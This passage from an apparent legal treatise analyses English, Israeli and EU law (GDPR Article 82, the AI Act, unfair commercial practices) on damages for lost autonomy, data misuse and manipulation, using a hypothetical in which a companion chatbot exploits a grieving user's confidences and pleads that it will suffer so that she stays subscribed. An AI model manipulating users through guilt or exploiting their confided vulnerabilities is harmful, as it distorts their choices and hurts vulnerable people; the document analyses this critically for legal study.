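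English and Israeli courts can both compensate a claimant's feelings about a lost choice, but not the lost choice alone. An Israeli claimant can sue over those feelings by themselves, whereas an English negligence claimant must first establish another injury.

### Control over private information

English judges have gone further in privacy cases, compensating victims for losing control over their private information as well as for distress. Journalists at Mirror Group Newspapers spent years listening to the voicemails of celebrities and people close to them. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), the High Court awarded eight victims between £72,500 and £260,250 each, and the Court of Appeal upheld the awards. Alan Yentob, a BBC executive, received £85,000 although the newspapers had published no stories based on his messages. The publisher argued that the victims could claim only for distress, but the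 judges held that the loss of control was a harm in its own right.

Courts can compensate loss of control when someone's voicemail is hacked but not when someone is operated on without informed consent, because the first claim is for misuse of private information and the second is for negligence. The first tort exists to protect people's control over their private information, so taking that control away is itself the harm it addresses. Negligence has no such specific purpose and requires separate proof of damage.

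*Lloyd v Google* (2021) shows how narrow the privacy rule is. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, alleged that Google had bypassed privacy settings on the iPhones of more than four million people in 2011 and 2012 to track their browsing. He sought the same sum for each of them, suggesting 750 pounds, without proving what any of them had suffered. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Lord Leggatt held that the Data Protection Act 1998 compensated financial loss or distress caused by a breach, and that the breach itself was neither. (EU courts have been more generous about loss of control over data under the GDPR.)

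Lloyd had relied on *Gulati*, but he was suing under the statute, not for misuse of private information. Leggatt added that even in a claim for misuse, a court would need to know what had happened to each person, since some people had used the internet heavily and others hardly at all. Hayut faced the same problem because some people drank much more milk than others, but an Israeli statute allowed her to estimate a total for the whole group.

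### Is the idea too broad?

The best argument for compensating lost autonomy is that consent rules exist to protect it. If courts compensated only bodily injury, a hospital that ignored those rules would usually pay nothing to patients who would probably have agreed to treatment, even though it had violated their right to decide.

The best-known case against compensating loss of autonomy by itself is *ACB v Thomson Medical* (2017), from Singapore. A fertility clinic had fertilised a woman's egg with a stranger's sperm instead of her husband's. The Court of Appeal refused to treat her loss of autonomy as a separate head of damage. It considered autonomy too contested a concept, thought it fitted poorly with the damage that negligence requires, and feared that it would let claimants avoid the usual limits on liability. The court instead recognised a narrower interest in "genetic affinity",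 the biological connection between parents and their children, and awarded her 30 per cent of the cost of raising the child.

The worry about breadth is understandable, because if lost choice were always a separate harm, almost every claimant could seek compensation for it. A careless driver who breaks a cyclist's leg also takes away her choice to go dancing that weekend, and a thief takes away the owner's choice of how to spend the money. The cyclist might also be paid twice, once for her pain and again for losing the choice to avoid it.

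Hayut's rule avoids double payment by combining lost autonomy and the resulting distress in one award. Courts could reasonably address the problem of breadth by compensating only interference with choices that some other rule already protects. Daaka had a right to information before surgery, Tnuva's customers had a right to an accurate label, and the phone-hacking victims had a right to keep their messages private. In each case the judges could identify the choice that mattered from that right, without needing a general theory of autonomy.

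The concern that claimants will avoid limits on liability is harder to answer in England. A claimant there cannot sue in negligence for distress alone, so she would have a strong reason to describe her distress as lost autonomy. Israeli courts had already accepted before *Daaka* that negligence could cover distress without physical injury, so Justice Or did not have to remove that limit. An English court that followed him would be changing much more of its law. This is a good reason for English courts to protect particular choices through particular torts or statutes, as they did for private information.

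### What Maria could recover

Maria's best chance is in Israel. Its Consumer Protection Law, as Hayut noted, prohibits businesses from exploiting a consumer's distress or exerting undue influence, so she would not have to rely on a doctor's duty of care. She also had a contractual right to stop her subscription, so the choice she lost is easy to identify. Her distress and shame are the kind of feelings the court requires, provided they come from the manipulation and not from her bereavement.

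Maria might not be able to rely on all of *Tnuva*, however. A company that hides an ingredient denies every buyer an informed choice, but a plea takes away a choice only if it works, and some users will cancel anyway. She would therefore probably still need the chat log or similar evidence to show that the message changed her decision. Any award would also be small. Hayut thought 8,000 shekels was too much even for Raabi, who had drunk large quantities of the milk.

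In England, a claim based on *Gulati* would be more promising than one based on *Rees*. Maria could argue that the company took away her control over private information by using her bereavement to keep her paying. The obstacle, as with intrusion upon seclusion, is that she had volunteered the information, whereas the journalists in *Gulati* had obtained the messages secretly. A court would have to decide whether the company misused Maria's information by using it against her.

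| Approach | Likely result for Maria | A fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Real feelings of violation (*Tnuva*) | She meets this requirement | She shrugged when she learned what the plea was for |
| A choice at the core of the person (*Prinir*) | Probably fails | The chatbot had talked her out of an operation or a medicine |
| Conventional award (*Rees*) | Fails | The company's negligence had caused an unwanted pregnancy |
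| No separate award in negligence (*Shaw*) | Fails | She had a psychiatric illness that her distress at the manipulation made worse |
| A narrower interest than autonomy (*ACB*) | Fails | A court recognised a specific interest, such as leaving a paid relationship freely |
| Control over private information (*Gulati*) | Uncertain | The company had passed her confidences to advertisers |
| No uniform award without proof of damage (*Lloyd*) | No obstacle to her own claim for distress | She sued for all subscribers without evidence about each |

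A group claim in Israel would raise a further difficulty. Suppose 100,000 subscribers received the plea and a survey found that 60,000 of them did not mind. Under Hayut's method, the company would pay for the other 40,000. But the 60,000 might include the most dependent users, who stayed because of the plea and are still content with their companion. A court that excluded them would treat the manipulation's success as evidence that it did no harm.

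## What counts as non-material damage under the GDPR?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can get compensation for distress, fear or annoyance, however slight, if she proves that a breach of the regulation caused it. She needs no diagnosis, and the defendant's conduct need not be outrageous. Someone like Maria can therefore get compensation more easily under the GDPR than under most of tort law, but the GDPR only covers the misuse of personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person.

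Maria's bereavement is personal data. The regulation counts almost anything a company does with such data as "processing", so the company processed it when its system stored what she had said, retrieved it and used it in a reply. (Whether this was unlawful depends on other parts of the GDPR.)

### Article 82 and its three conditions

Article 82 entitles anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation to compensation, whether the damage is material or non-material. The claimant must prove an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. She normally sues the controller, the company or public body that decides why and how to process the data. The controller can then escape liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for what caused the damage.

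The GDPR does not define damage, but two of its recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) give some guidance. Recital 85 lists harms that a data breach may cause, including identity theft, damage to reputation and "loss of control" over personal data. Under Recital 146, courts should interpret damage broadly and give victims "full and effective compensation".

National courts decide these claims, but they can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the regulation means. The CJEU has held that "damage" has the same meaning in every member state, while each state uses its own rules to calculate compensation. Those rules must not treat GDPR claims worse than similar domestic claims or make compensation excessively difficult to obtain. A French judge and a German judge should therefore agree on whether Maria's shame counts as damage, but they may award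 her different amounts.

### Offence and fear

The first major case concerned Österreichische Post, an Austrian company that traded in addresses. From 2017 it used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, so that it could sell address lists for targeted advertising. It inferred that one man strongly favoured a particular party. The company told nobody else, but the man was offended and said he felt upset and exposed. He asked for 1,000 euros in compensation. The Austrian courts refused because his feelings did not reach the level of seriousness that Austrian law required.

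In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, because Article 82 mentions damage separately and the word would be superfluous if every infringement counted. It also held that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, partly because different judges would set different minimums. Maria would therefore not have to show that her shame was "serious and prolonged", as she would in Canada. The claimant still had to prove that his upset amounted to damage, and the CJEU did not explain how.

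Seven months later, the CJEU considered whether fear can be non-material damage. In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's computer system and that data about millions of people had appeared on the internet. One of those people sued because she feared that somebody would misuse her data. According to the press release *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU held that such fear can in itself be non-material damage. The national court must check that the fear is well founded, given the circumstances and the person concerned. The CJEU also held that the agency had to prove that its security measures were appropriate.

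The CJEU requires judges to examine whether each person's fear is genuine, whereas the US Supreme Court relied on fixed categories in *Metro-North v. Buckley*, the asbestos case, so that judges would not have to.

### Why the company's guilt does not raise the award

Three judgments from 2024 established that Article 82 compensates victims and does not punish defendants. In *Juris* (available on BAILII), a German lawyer had told a legal database company to stop using his data for marketing. It sent him three more advertising leaflets, and he claimed compensation for losing control over his data. The CJEU held that an infringement is not damage in itself, even when the infringed rule gives the individual a right, such as the right to object to marketing. Multiple infringements do not increase the award, because compensation covers only the damage actually suffered.

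The company had blamed an employee who failed to follow instructions. The CJEU rejected this defence because a controller must make sure that its staff apply its instructions correctly. The same reasoning should prevent Maria's company from blaming an unexpected reply by its chatbot. In many dignitary torts, she would have to find a person who intended to distress her or knew of the risk. Under Article 82, the court presumes that the controller was at fault unless the controller proves otherwise.

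*Scalable Capital* concerned investors whose data had been stolen from a trading app. The German court that referred the case thought a loss of data should count for less than a physical injury. The CJEU disagreed, holding that non-material damage from a data breach is not "by its nature" less significant than physical injury. But it allowed courts to award a very small sum where the damage is slight, provided the sum compensates for it in full.

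On the same day, the CJEU decided *PS GbR* (2024). A tax adviser had posted two clients' tax return to their old address, where a new occupant opened the envelope by mistake. The clients claimed 15,000 euros, although nobody could establish how much he had read. The CJEU held that they did not have to prove that anyone had read the return. Their fear that someone had read it could be enough if they proved both the fear and "its negative consequences", but merely saying they were afraid was not enough.

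The German court in *PS GbR* had also asked whether awards should be high enough to deter companies, which might otherwise find it cheaper to pay compensation than to obey the law. The CJEU said no. Regulators can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the criteria for setting those fines do not apply to compensation.

### Everyday feelings

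*IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) is the most useful of these judgments for Maria. A man applied for a job at a German bank through a professional networking site. An employee tried to tell him that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but she sent the message to a former colleague of his, who forwarded it to him and asked whether he was looking for a job. The applicant worried that others in his industry would find out, and felt humiliated that a former colleague knew about his failed negotiations.

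A court in Darmstadt awarded the claimant 1,000 euros. An appeal court in Frankfurt overturned the award, holding that he had not proved any specific harm and that humiliation would not count anyway. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) then asked the CJEU whether annoyance, worry and similar feelings, which are part of everyday life, could be enough. The CJEU held in September 2025 that they can, if the claimant proves that the infringement caused these feelings, "with their negative consequences".

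This phrase is not entirely clear, because the CJEU also said in *Quirin Privatbank* that claimants need not prove "additional tangible adverse consequences". A sensible reading is that claimants must give the judge some concrete evidence that the feeling was real, such as lost sleep or messages to a friend, but need not show that it led to any further loss. Maria's distress and shame could meet that test.

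The judgment also ruled out two factors that German judges normally consider when awarding money for non-material damage. One is the defendant's degree of fault. The BGH relied heavily on fault in the case of Princess Caroline of Monaco's son, but Maria could not use the company's motive to increase an award under Article 82. She could still be compensated for any extra distress from discovering that the company had deliberately exploited her grief, since that distress is part of her damage.

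The other factor is an order forbidding the defendant to repeat the infringement. German courts may award less money, or none, to a claimant who obtains such an order, but the CJEU held that the order cannot reduce compensation under Article 82, because preventing future harm does not compensate for harm already suffered. An apology can replace money if national law allows this and the apology fully makes up for the damage.

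### When the claimant caused the damage

Because there is no minimum level of damage, it is tempting to provoke claims. In March 2023, an Austrian man known as TC subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. Thirteen days later he asked for a copy of the data it held about him, which is his right under the GDPR. The optician refused, and he claimed 1,000 euros in compensation. According to the optician, reports and blog posts showed that TC did this to many companies.

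In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU held that a company may refuse even a first access request if it proves that the person made it only to create a claim for compensation. It also held that genuine claimants can be compensated for damage caused by an unlawful refusal, including uncertainty about whether the company has processed their data, unless their own conduct was the "determining cause" of the damage.

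Before suing, Maria could use her right of access to request her conversations and whatever the system had stored about her bereavement, and so obtain much of the evidence she needs. Checking whether the company used her data lawfully is a proper reason for a request, even if she later claims compensation.

The company might argue that Maria's own conduct was the determining cause, because she volunteered the information and then chose to stay. This argument is weak for her distress, since she confided in the chatbot for comfort, not to create a claim, and the company decided how to use what she told it. As in tort law, the argument is stronger for the fees she paid in the later months.

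### Is loss of control a harm or only a cause of harm?

Suppose a company's poor security lets strangers copy a customer's phone number, and he finds out but is not bothered. He can claim compensation if losing control over data is damage in itself, but not if it is only a possible cause of damage, because he suffered no fear or annoyance.

The CJEU's wording supports both the view that loss of control over data is itself damage and the view that it can only cause damage. In the Bulgarian case, the court read recital 85 as showing that lawmakers meant damage to include the "mere" loss of control, even without misuse. In *PS GbR*, it said that a loss of control "may constitute" damage. But in *Quirin Privatbank* it said that the loss may be enough "to cause" damage, and Clyde & Co's *Loss of control over personal data* (2025) cites two earlier judgments with similar wording.

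German courts have faced this problem most often because of Facebook. In April 2021, strangers published data about more than 500 million Facebook users, which they had collected through the site's phone number search function, according to the law firm DLA Piper. One user sued in Bonn and won 250 euros. According to 2B Advice's *Facebook scraping* (2024), the appeal court in Cologne dismissed his claim because loss of control was not enough and he had suffered no psychological impairment beyond it. In November 2024, the BGH sided with the user, holding that even a brief loss of control can be non-material damage, without any misuse of the data or other noticeable consequences.

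The Regional Court of Erfurt was less sure and asked the CJEU whether a mere, short-term loss of control is damage. The Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg, in its *Endurteil v. 27.06.2025* (2025), refused to pause a similar case because it considered the matter settled. The Erfurt court later withdrew its question, and the CJEU confirmed the withdrawal in February 2026 without answering the question.

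By then the BGH had defended its position in a second case. A music streaming service had ended its contract with a company that processed its users' data, but had not made sure that the company deleted every copy. Some of the data later appeared for sale on the darknet. In its judgment of November 2025, the BGH acknowledged that the CJEU's wording was inconsistent and varied between languages. But it was unclear to the BGH what the damage could be if loss of control only causes damage and the claimant need not prove any further tangible consequences. Allnutt and Becker (2026) explain in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* that there would have to be an "intermediate stage" between the loss of control and its tangible consequences.

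Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) strongly criticises the BGH for not referring the matter to the CJEU. It points out that *Quirin Privatbank* described the damage as negative feelings "caused by" a loss of control. This answers the BGH's puzzle well, because fear or annoyance could be the missing stage, but it does not explain why the CJEU keeps including "mere" loss of control among the types of damage.

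The two sides also disagree about whether a person can lose control of data that has already leaked. The streaming customer's email address had appeared in earlier breaches. The BGH thought that each new theft makes the loss of control worse, so earlier leaks can at most reduce the award. Clyde & Co replies that nobody can lose control of the same data twice. The BGH's view is more convincing where a new thief obtains the data, since each additional holder adds a risk of misuse.

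*Brillen Rottler*, decided four months after the BGH's second ruling, probably supports the German position. The CJEU held that non-material damage "encompasses the loss of control" over personal data, and Allnutt and Becker read this as confirming that the loss can itself be the harm. But the claimant must have "actually suffered such damage", which could mean either that he really lost control or that he minded losing it. A claimant who did not mind therefore has a good claim under the BGH's approach and an uncertain one elsewhere. Israeli judges faced a similar choice over lost autonomy and decided to compensate only people who minded.

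Even in Germany, not every misuse of data counts as a loss of control. The *Juris* case returned to a German appeal court, which dismissed the lawyer's claim in March 2026. According to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026), the court required a realistic risk that the data would spread beyond anyone's control. An infringement between two parties who already deal with each other is not enough by itself. The lawyer had also published his name and business address on his website, and he said he did not fear that the printer or the postal service would misuse them.

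This reasoning weakens Maria's case. She lost control in the ordinary sense, because the company used her grief for a purpose she would never have agreed to. But the information never left the company, so the court would probably find that she had not lost control over who had it. She should therefore base her claim on how the company's use of her grief made her feel.

### What courts have awarded

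Most awards have been modest. In the Facebook case, the BGH considered about 100 euros appropriate for the loss of control alone, according to Taylor Wessing's *To the point* (2024). In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), described in Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025*, the EU's General Court made its first award for an unlawful transfer of data abroad. The Commission had appealed or faced an appeal when Mondaq wrote. At the other extreme, the General Court made a far larger award to a scientist in October 2025, as Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* reports. (Both General Court cases arose under parallel rules for EU institutions, not under the GDPR itself.)

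| Case | What happened | Award for non-material damage |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook scraping (BGH, 2024) | Strangers collected and published users' data | About 100 euros suggested |
| *Bindl* (General Court, 2025) | The European Commission sent a person's data to the United States without valid safeguards | 400 euros |
| *Quirin Privatbank* (Darmstadt, 2020) | A bank revealed a job applicant's salary negotiations to a former colleague | 1,000 euros, overturned on appeal |
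| Meta's tracking tools (Leipzig, 2025) | Meta followed a user's activity on other companies' websites and apps | 5,000 euros |
| *OC v Commission* (General Court, 2025) | The EU's anti-fraud office published personal information about a scientist in a press release | 50,000 euros |

The Leipzig award is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's case law, which requires proof that the particular claimant suffered damage. The Regional Court relied on how an average person would feel about such extensive tracking, which is only indirect evidence of that damage, and did not question the user in person. It also held that the sum should exceed the usual German awards. Extensive tracking can cause more distress than a leaked phone number, which would justify a higher sum. Other German courts have awarded less over the same tools.

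### Why the sums stay low

A purely compensatory award cannot exceed the claimant's own damage, and most people whose data is misused suffer only mild, brief distress. Even if the company acted deliberately, broke several rules or made a large profit, the judge may not increase the award. Those factors would matter if the award were meant to punish or deter.

The German court in *PS GbR* had good reason to worry about the result. Suppose Maria's company keeps 100,000 subscribers for an extra eight months by unlawfully using what they confided, and collects 160 euros from each, or 16 million euros in total. If 2,000 of them sue, and each receives 100 euros for distress plus a refund of the 160 euros, the company pays 520,000 euros. It keeps almost all of its gain unless a regulator fines it.

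If all six million German users affected by the Facebook leak claimed 100 euros each, however, the total would be 600 million euros before legal costs (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The BGH's view makes such mass claims easier, because a lawyer can more easily prove that thousands of people lost control over their data than what each of them felt.

National courts cannot reduce awards to almost nothing either. The BGH doubted whether an award of less than 10 euros would be compatible with EU law, as Clyde & Co notes, since compensation must be effective. (Courts and scholars have proposed several other ways to put a sum on such harms.)

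### England after *Farley v Paymaster*

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 82, in its own law after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 confirms that non-material damage includes distress. English judges were still sceptical of small claims. *GDPR compensation claims*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, describes cases in which they doubted that the harm was serious enough. In *Lloyd v Google*, the UK Supreme Court refused compensation for loss of control alone, but it was applying an older Act and did not decide the matter under the GDPR.

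The Court of Appeal rejected a threshold of seriousness in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025). A pension administrator had posted the annual statements of several hundred current and former police officers to out-of-date addresses. The statements contained dates of birth, national insurance numbers and pay details. The High Court had allowed only 14 claims to continue, because the other claimants could not show that anyone had opened their envelopes. The Court of Appeal allowed the other claims to continue. It held that the claimants did not need to prove that a stranger had read their statements, and that they could be compensated for fear of misuse if the fear was objectively well founded. It left the High Court to decide which claims met that test.

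English courts no longer have to follow new CJEU judgments, but they may take them into account, and in *Farley* the Court of Appeal largely did. This gives Maria a much better claim in England than she has in negligence or under *Wilkinson v Downton*, both of which require an illness. The practical obstacle is cost, because English courts often send low-value data claims to the small claims procedure, where the winner cannot normally recover her lawyer's fees.

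### What Maria would have to prove

Maria's feelings are the kind that counts as non-material damage, even though they are mild. She can prove them with her own testimony, supported by anything she wrote or told a friend at the time. If the infringement also kept her subscribed, her 160 euros in fees are material damage, which Article 82 also covers.

The causal link is harder to prove, because her distress must result from the unlawful use of her data and not simply from the manipulation. In the chatbot's message, the reminder of her bereavement used something personal she had confided, so distress about it can be traced to that use. But the statement that the chatbot would suffer could have gone to any subscriber. If that was what upset her, the company can argue that she would have felt the same without any misuse of her data.

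The GDPR may therefore treat two manipulated users differently. Suppose another subscriber receives only the general plea, stays for eight months and feels just as ashamed as Maria. He has no claim under Article 82 unless he can show that the company misused his data in some other way, for instance by unlawfully profiling him to choose the plea most likely to work.

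## Which European rules does a manipulative chatbot break, and which of them pay the victim?

Maria's chatbot may break four sets of EU rules. The GDPR limits what the company can do with the things she confided, the AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, consumer law bans unfair pressure on customers, and product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Her best claims are under the GDPR and consumer law. The AI Act comes closest to describing what happened to her but gives victims no right to compensation, and product liability law excludes her because she has no diagnosis.

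### Duties under the GDPR

To get compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, Maria must show that the company broke another rule in the regulation. The most general one is fairness. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advises companies not to exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities when processing personal data. Its social media guidelines also list "emotional steering", such as wording that makes users feel guilty, as a deceptive design. These guidelines do not bind courts, but they fit the reminder of Maria's bereavement well.

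The company also needs a lawful basis for each use of Maria's data. A companion chatbot cannot respond to a grieving user without processing what she says, so the company can probably rely on its contract with her for ordinary conversation. It can hardly argue that it had to bring up her bereavement to perform a contract she was trying to end. A company may process data for its own legitimate interests, which include keeping customers, but it must weigh those interests against the user's. Maria would not reasonably expect the company to use her grief to keep her as a customer.

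Another possible basis is consent, which must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. If Maria ticked a box for "personalised conversations" when she signed up, she did not specifically agree to this use. If she had to agree to unnecessary processing to use the service, she may not have agreed freely either.

Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Companies usually need explicit consent to process such data. Bereavement is not on the list, but people who talk about a death usually reveal other things too. If Maria mentioned that she had started taking antidepressants or had stopped going to church, the company holds special-category data about her. The CJEU has interpreted these categories broadly, so they can include information that reveals such facts only indirectly.

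Finally, companies must build data protection into their systems from the start, a duty called data protection by design. For example, Maria's company could have stopped the chatbot from retrieving personal memories when a user asked to cancel.

National data protection authorities enforce these duties. They can fine a company and order it to change its practices, and Maria can complain to them for free. The fines go to the state, so she would have to claim compensation separately, normally in court.

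### The Replika decision

The best-known GDPR decision on a companion chatbot concerns Replika, an app made by the American company Luka. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, partly because the chatbot was designed to influence users' moods.

In April 2025, the authority fined Luka 5 million euros. It found that the company had not properly identified a lawful basis for processing personal data, had given users inadequate information and had no effective age checks, although it said minors could not use the app. The lack of age checks also breached the duty of data protection by design. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats age verification as the most immediate test for other companion companies.

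The decision confirms that an American companion-chatbot company must obey the GDPR when it serves people in Europe. It supports Maria's case less than the authority's early concerns suggest, because none of the three findings was that Replika had manipulated anyone. A company could fix all three problems and still train its chatbot to plead with users who try to leave.

### When the words cause the harm

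Courts are unlikely to apply the GDPR's fairness rule if the chatbot's plea used nothing personal about the subscriber. He could still argue that the chatbot processed his request to cancel in order to write its reply, and did so unfairly. But by that reasoning, anyone who emailed an insult to a customer would break data protection law by processing the customer's address, and the GDPR would regulate rudeness in general.

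A user in this position needs a rule about influence itself. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has two.

### What the AI Act forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems, and Article 5(1)(b) has banned systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendments did not weaken any rule already in force and added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

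| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The plea is manipulative, but grief is probably not a listed vulnerability |
| Behaviour | Aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect | Same | She stayed subscribed |
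| Judgement | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | No separate requirement | Arguable |
| Decision | Causes a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement | The chat log may prove it |
| Harm | Causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Same | Doubtful |

The word "purposefully" appears only in the first ban, where it describes the technique, not the harm. The Act's introductory recitals explain that a company does not have to intend significant harm, and under both bans it is enough that the system has the *effect* of distorting behaviour. But the word is still hard to apply if a company trained its chatbot only to reduce cancellations and the chatbot produced the plea on its own.

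The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) reduce this difficulty. They cover techniques that objectively aim to undermine a person's free choice, and they recognise that a system may learn to manipulate from its training without anyone intending it. A company has a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The guidelines are not binding, and the CJEU could interpret the word more narrowly.

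*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that the Act does not fit companion chatbots well, partly because of its approach to intention. Language models often seem human even when nobody designed them to, and developers may not be able to control this fully. This is a good reason not to infer purpose from a warm tone, but it does little to excuse a company that saw in its records that its chatbot was pleading with departing customers and let it continue.

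The second ban does not require purpose, but it covers only a short list of vulnerabilities. According to the guidelines, loneliness is not covered, because anyone may experience it and it is not specifically tied to social or economic position. Bereavement is probably excluded too. The guidelines add that exploiting such feelings may still fall under the first ban.

Teo and her co-authors criticise laws that rely on fixed categories of vulnerable people. They describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop during a relationship with a chatbot and nobody could fully specify in advance. Someone might be resilient when she subscribes and dependent six months later. Maria's vulnerability was partly of this kind, because the company could exploit her grief only after she had confided in its chatbot.

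### How much harm is significant?

The harm requirement is Maria's biggest problem under the AI Act. The recitals refer to important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and to harm that builds up over time. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One example in the guidelines is a companion app that uses emotional cues to encourage addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. A companion app that is merely warm and engaging is not normally covered.

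Maria's loss of 160 euros and her shame are probably not significant by this standard. But a regulator would not have to base its case on her. If it found from records that the same plea kept severely depressed users from leaving, it could use their cases to establish the likely harm, and the ban would then protect Maria too.

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the Act will prevent the harm done by long, manipulative conversations. He is mainly concerned with therapeutic chatbots, which might reinforce a user's low mood over weeks, months or years. Each conversation could seem insignificant even if the user's mental health was steadily getting worse.

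The recital on accumulated harm resolves only part of this criticism. Article 5(1)(a) also requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and a gradual decline may not include one. Krook's objection is therefore stronger in cases of emotional dependence than in Maria's case, because she made a clear decision to cancel and then reversed it.

Krook also argues that telling users they are talking to an AI is not enough, because they may become attached anyway. He cites evidence that such labels can increase users' trust. In one of the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues on flattering advice, a label made no significant difference. Maria knew from the start that her companion was software, so a label would probably not have helped her.

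### A ban without compensation

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the Act does not give people a right to compensation when a company breaks the ban.

National law may partly fill this gap. In Germany, people can claim damages when someone breaks a law meant to protect people like them, and Article 5 could plausibly count as such a law. But German law generally allows compensation for non-material harm only where legislation provides for it, such as for injury to health, or for serious infringements of the right of personality. So even if Maria's claim succeeded, she might recover only her fees.

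In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make national claims easier. Courts could have presumed, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have helped people like Maria prove their claims, but it would not have required courts to compensate kinds of harm, such as shame, that their national law did not already cover.

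The proposal still has supporters. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the proposal's withdrawal and the case for a new approach. A week later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

### Unfair pressure on consumers

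The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 does not mention AI, but it fits Maria's situation well. It bans aggressive practices, in which a business's harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice. The practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to make a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have made. Keeping a subscription counts, because the term includes decisions not to act.

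To decide whether a practice is aggressive, courts consider, among other things, whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, and whether it put up disproportionate obstacles when she tried to end her contract. Maria can rely on both factors. The company may say that no employee knew about her bereavement, but she can answer that it designed its system to remember such information.

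The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including telling a customer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if she does not buy. "I will suffer if you go" uses the same kind of guilt, but a chatbot has no livelihood to lose, so Maria would do better to rely on the general ban on aggressive practices.

A victim would not need to show that the company treated other customers the same way. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He timed his cancellation by that date and ended up paying for two services at once. The CJEU held that giving wrong information to one customer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the company did not intend to mislead him. The case concerned misleading information, not pressure, but it suggests that courts will not ignore a practice just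 because it affected one person and cost little.

### *Compass Banca* and the average consumer

Under EU consumer law, a practice is normally assessed by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Maria's company could argue that such a person would recognise the plea as nonsense and cancel. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the CJEU considered how realistic this imaginary consumer has to be.

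Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority considered the practice aggressive and fined the bank. The authority was concerned about framing, the way that presenting a choice differently can change what people decide, because customers might think they had to buy the insurance to get a loan.

The CJEU held that cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in judgement, can impair even an average consumer's decisions. But it held that offering the two products together was not automatically aggressive or unfair. The authority had to show that a bias was likely to affect a reasonably careful consumer strongly enough to materially distort her behaviour.

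This helps Maria because the company cannot assume that reasonable people are immune to guilt. She would still need evidence that the plea worked on such people. The company's cancellation figures would be more useful for this than the goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, which did not involve cancelling a subscription.

The directive also lets courts judge a practice by its effect on an average member of a vulnerable group, but it mentions groups that are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and this list doesn't include grief either.

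### What a consumer can recover

National authorities and courts enforce the directive, and many countries also allow consumer organisations to sue. Since 2022, individual victims must have access to "proportionate and effective" remedies, including compensation for damage and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Maria could therefore seek a refund of her 160 euros even though the company had provided the service for those eight months.

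The directive does not specify whether compensation includes distress, so this depends on national law. In Germany, consumers can claim damages from a business that intentionally or carelessly used an unfair practice, but probably only for financial loss. Since 2014, British law has allowed consumers to claim for alarm or distress caused by a misleading or aggressive practice, even without a diagnosis. Maria would have to show that the plea was a significant factor in her decision to enter a contract or make a payment. Her monthly payments arguably qualify.

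Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved organisations can sue on behalf of many consumers to stop a practice or obtain compensation. The directive covers all four sets of rules discussed here, but it only provides a procedure. The right to compensation must come from another law, so adding the AI Act to the directive's list of covered laws does not create a claim for damages.

This procedure is better suited to recovering Maria's fees than to compensating her distress. An organisation acting for 100,000 subscribers could ask the court to make the company repay what each person paid for the months after a plea. It would still have to show that the pleas kept them subscribed, rather than habit or affection. The company's tests could help the court estimate how many people stayed because of a plea, but not how ashamed each person felt.

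### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

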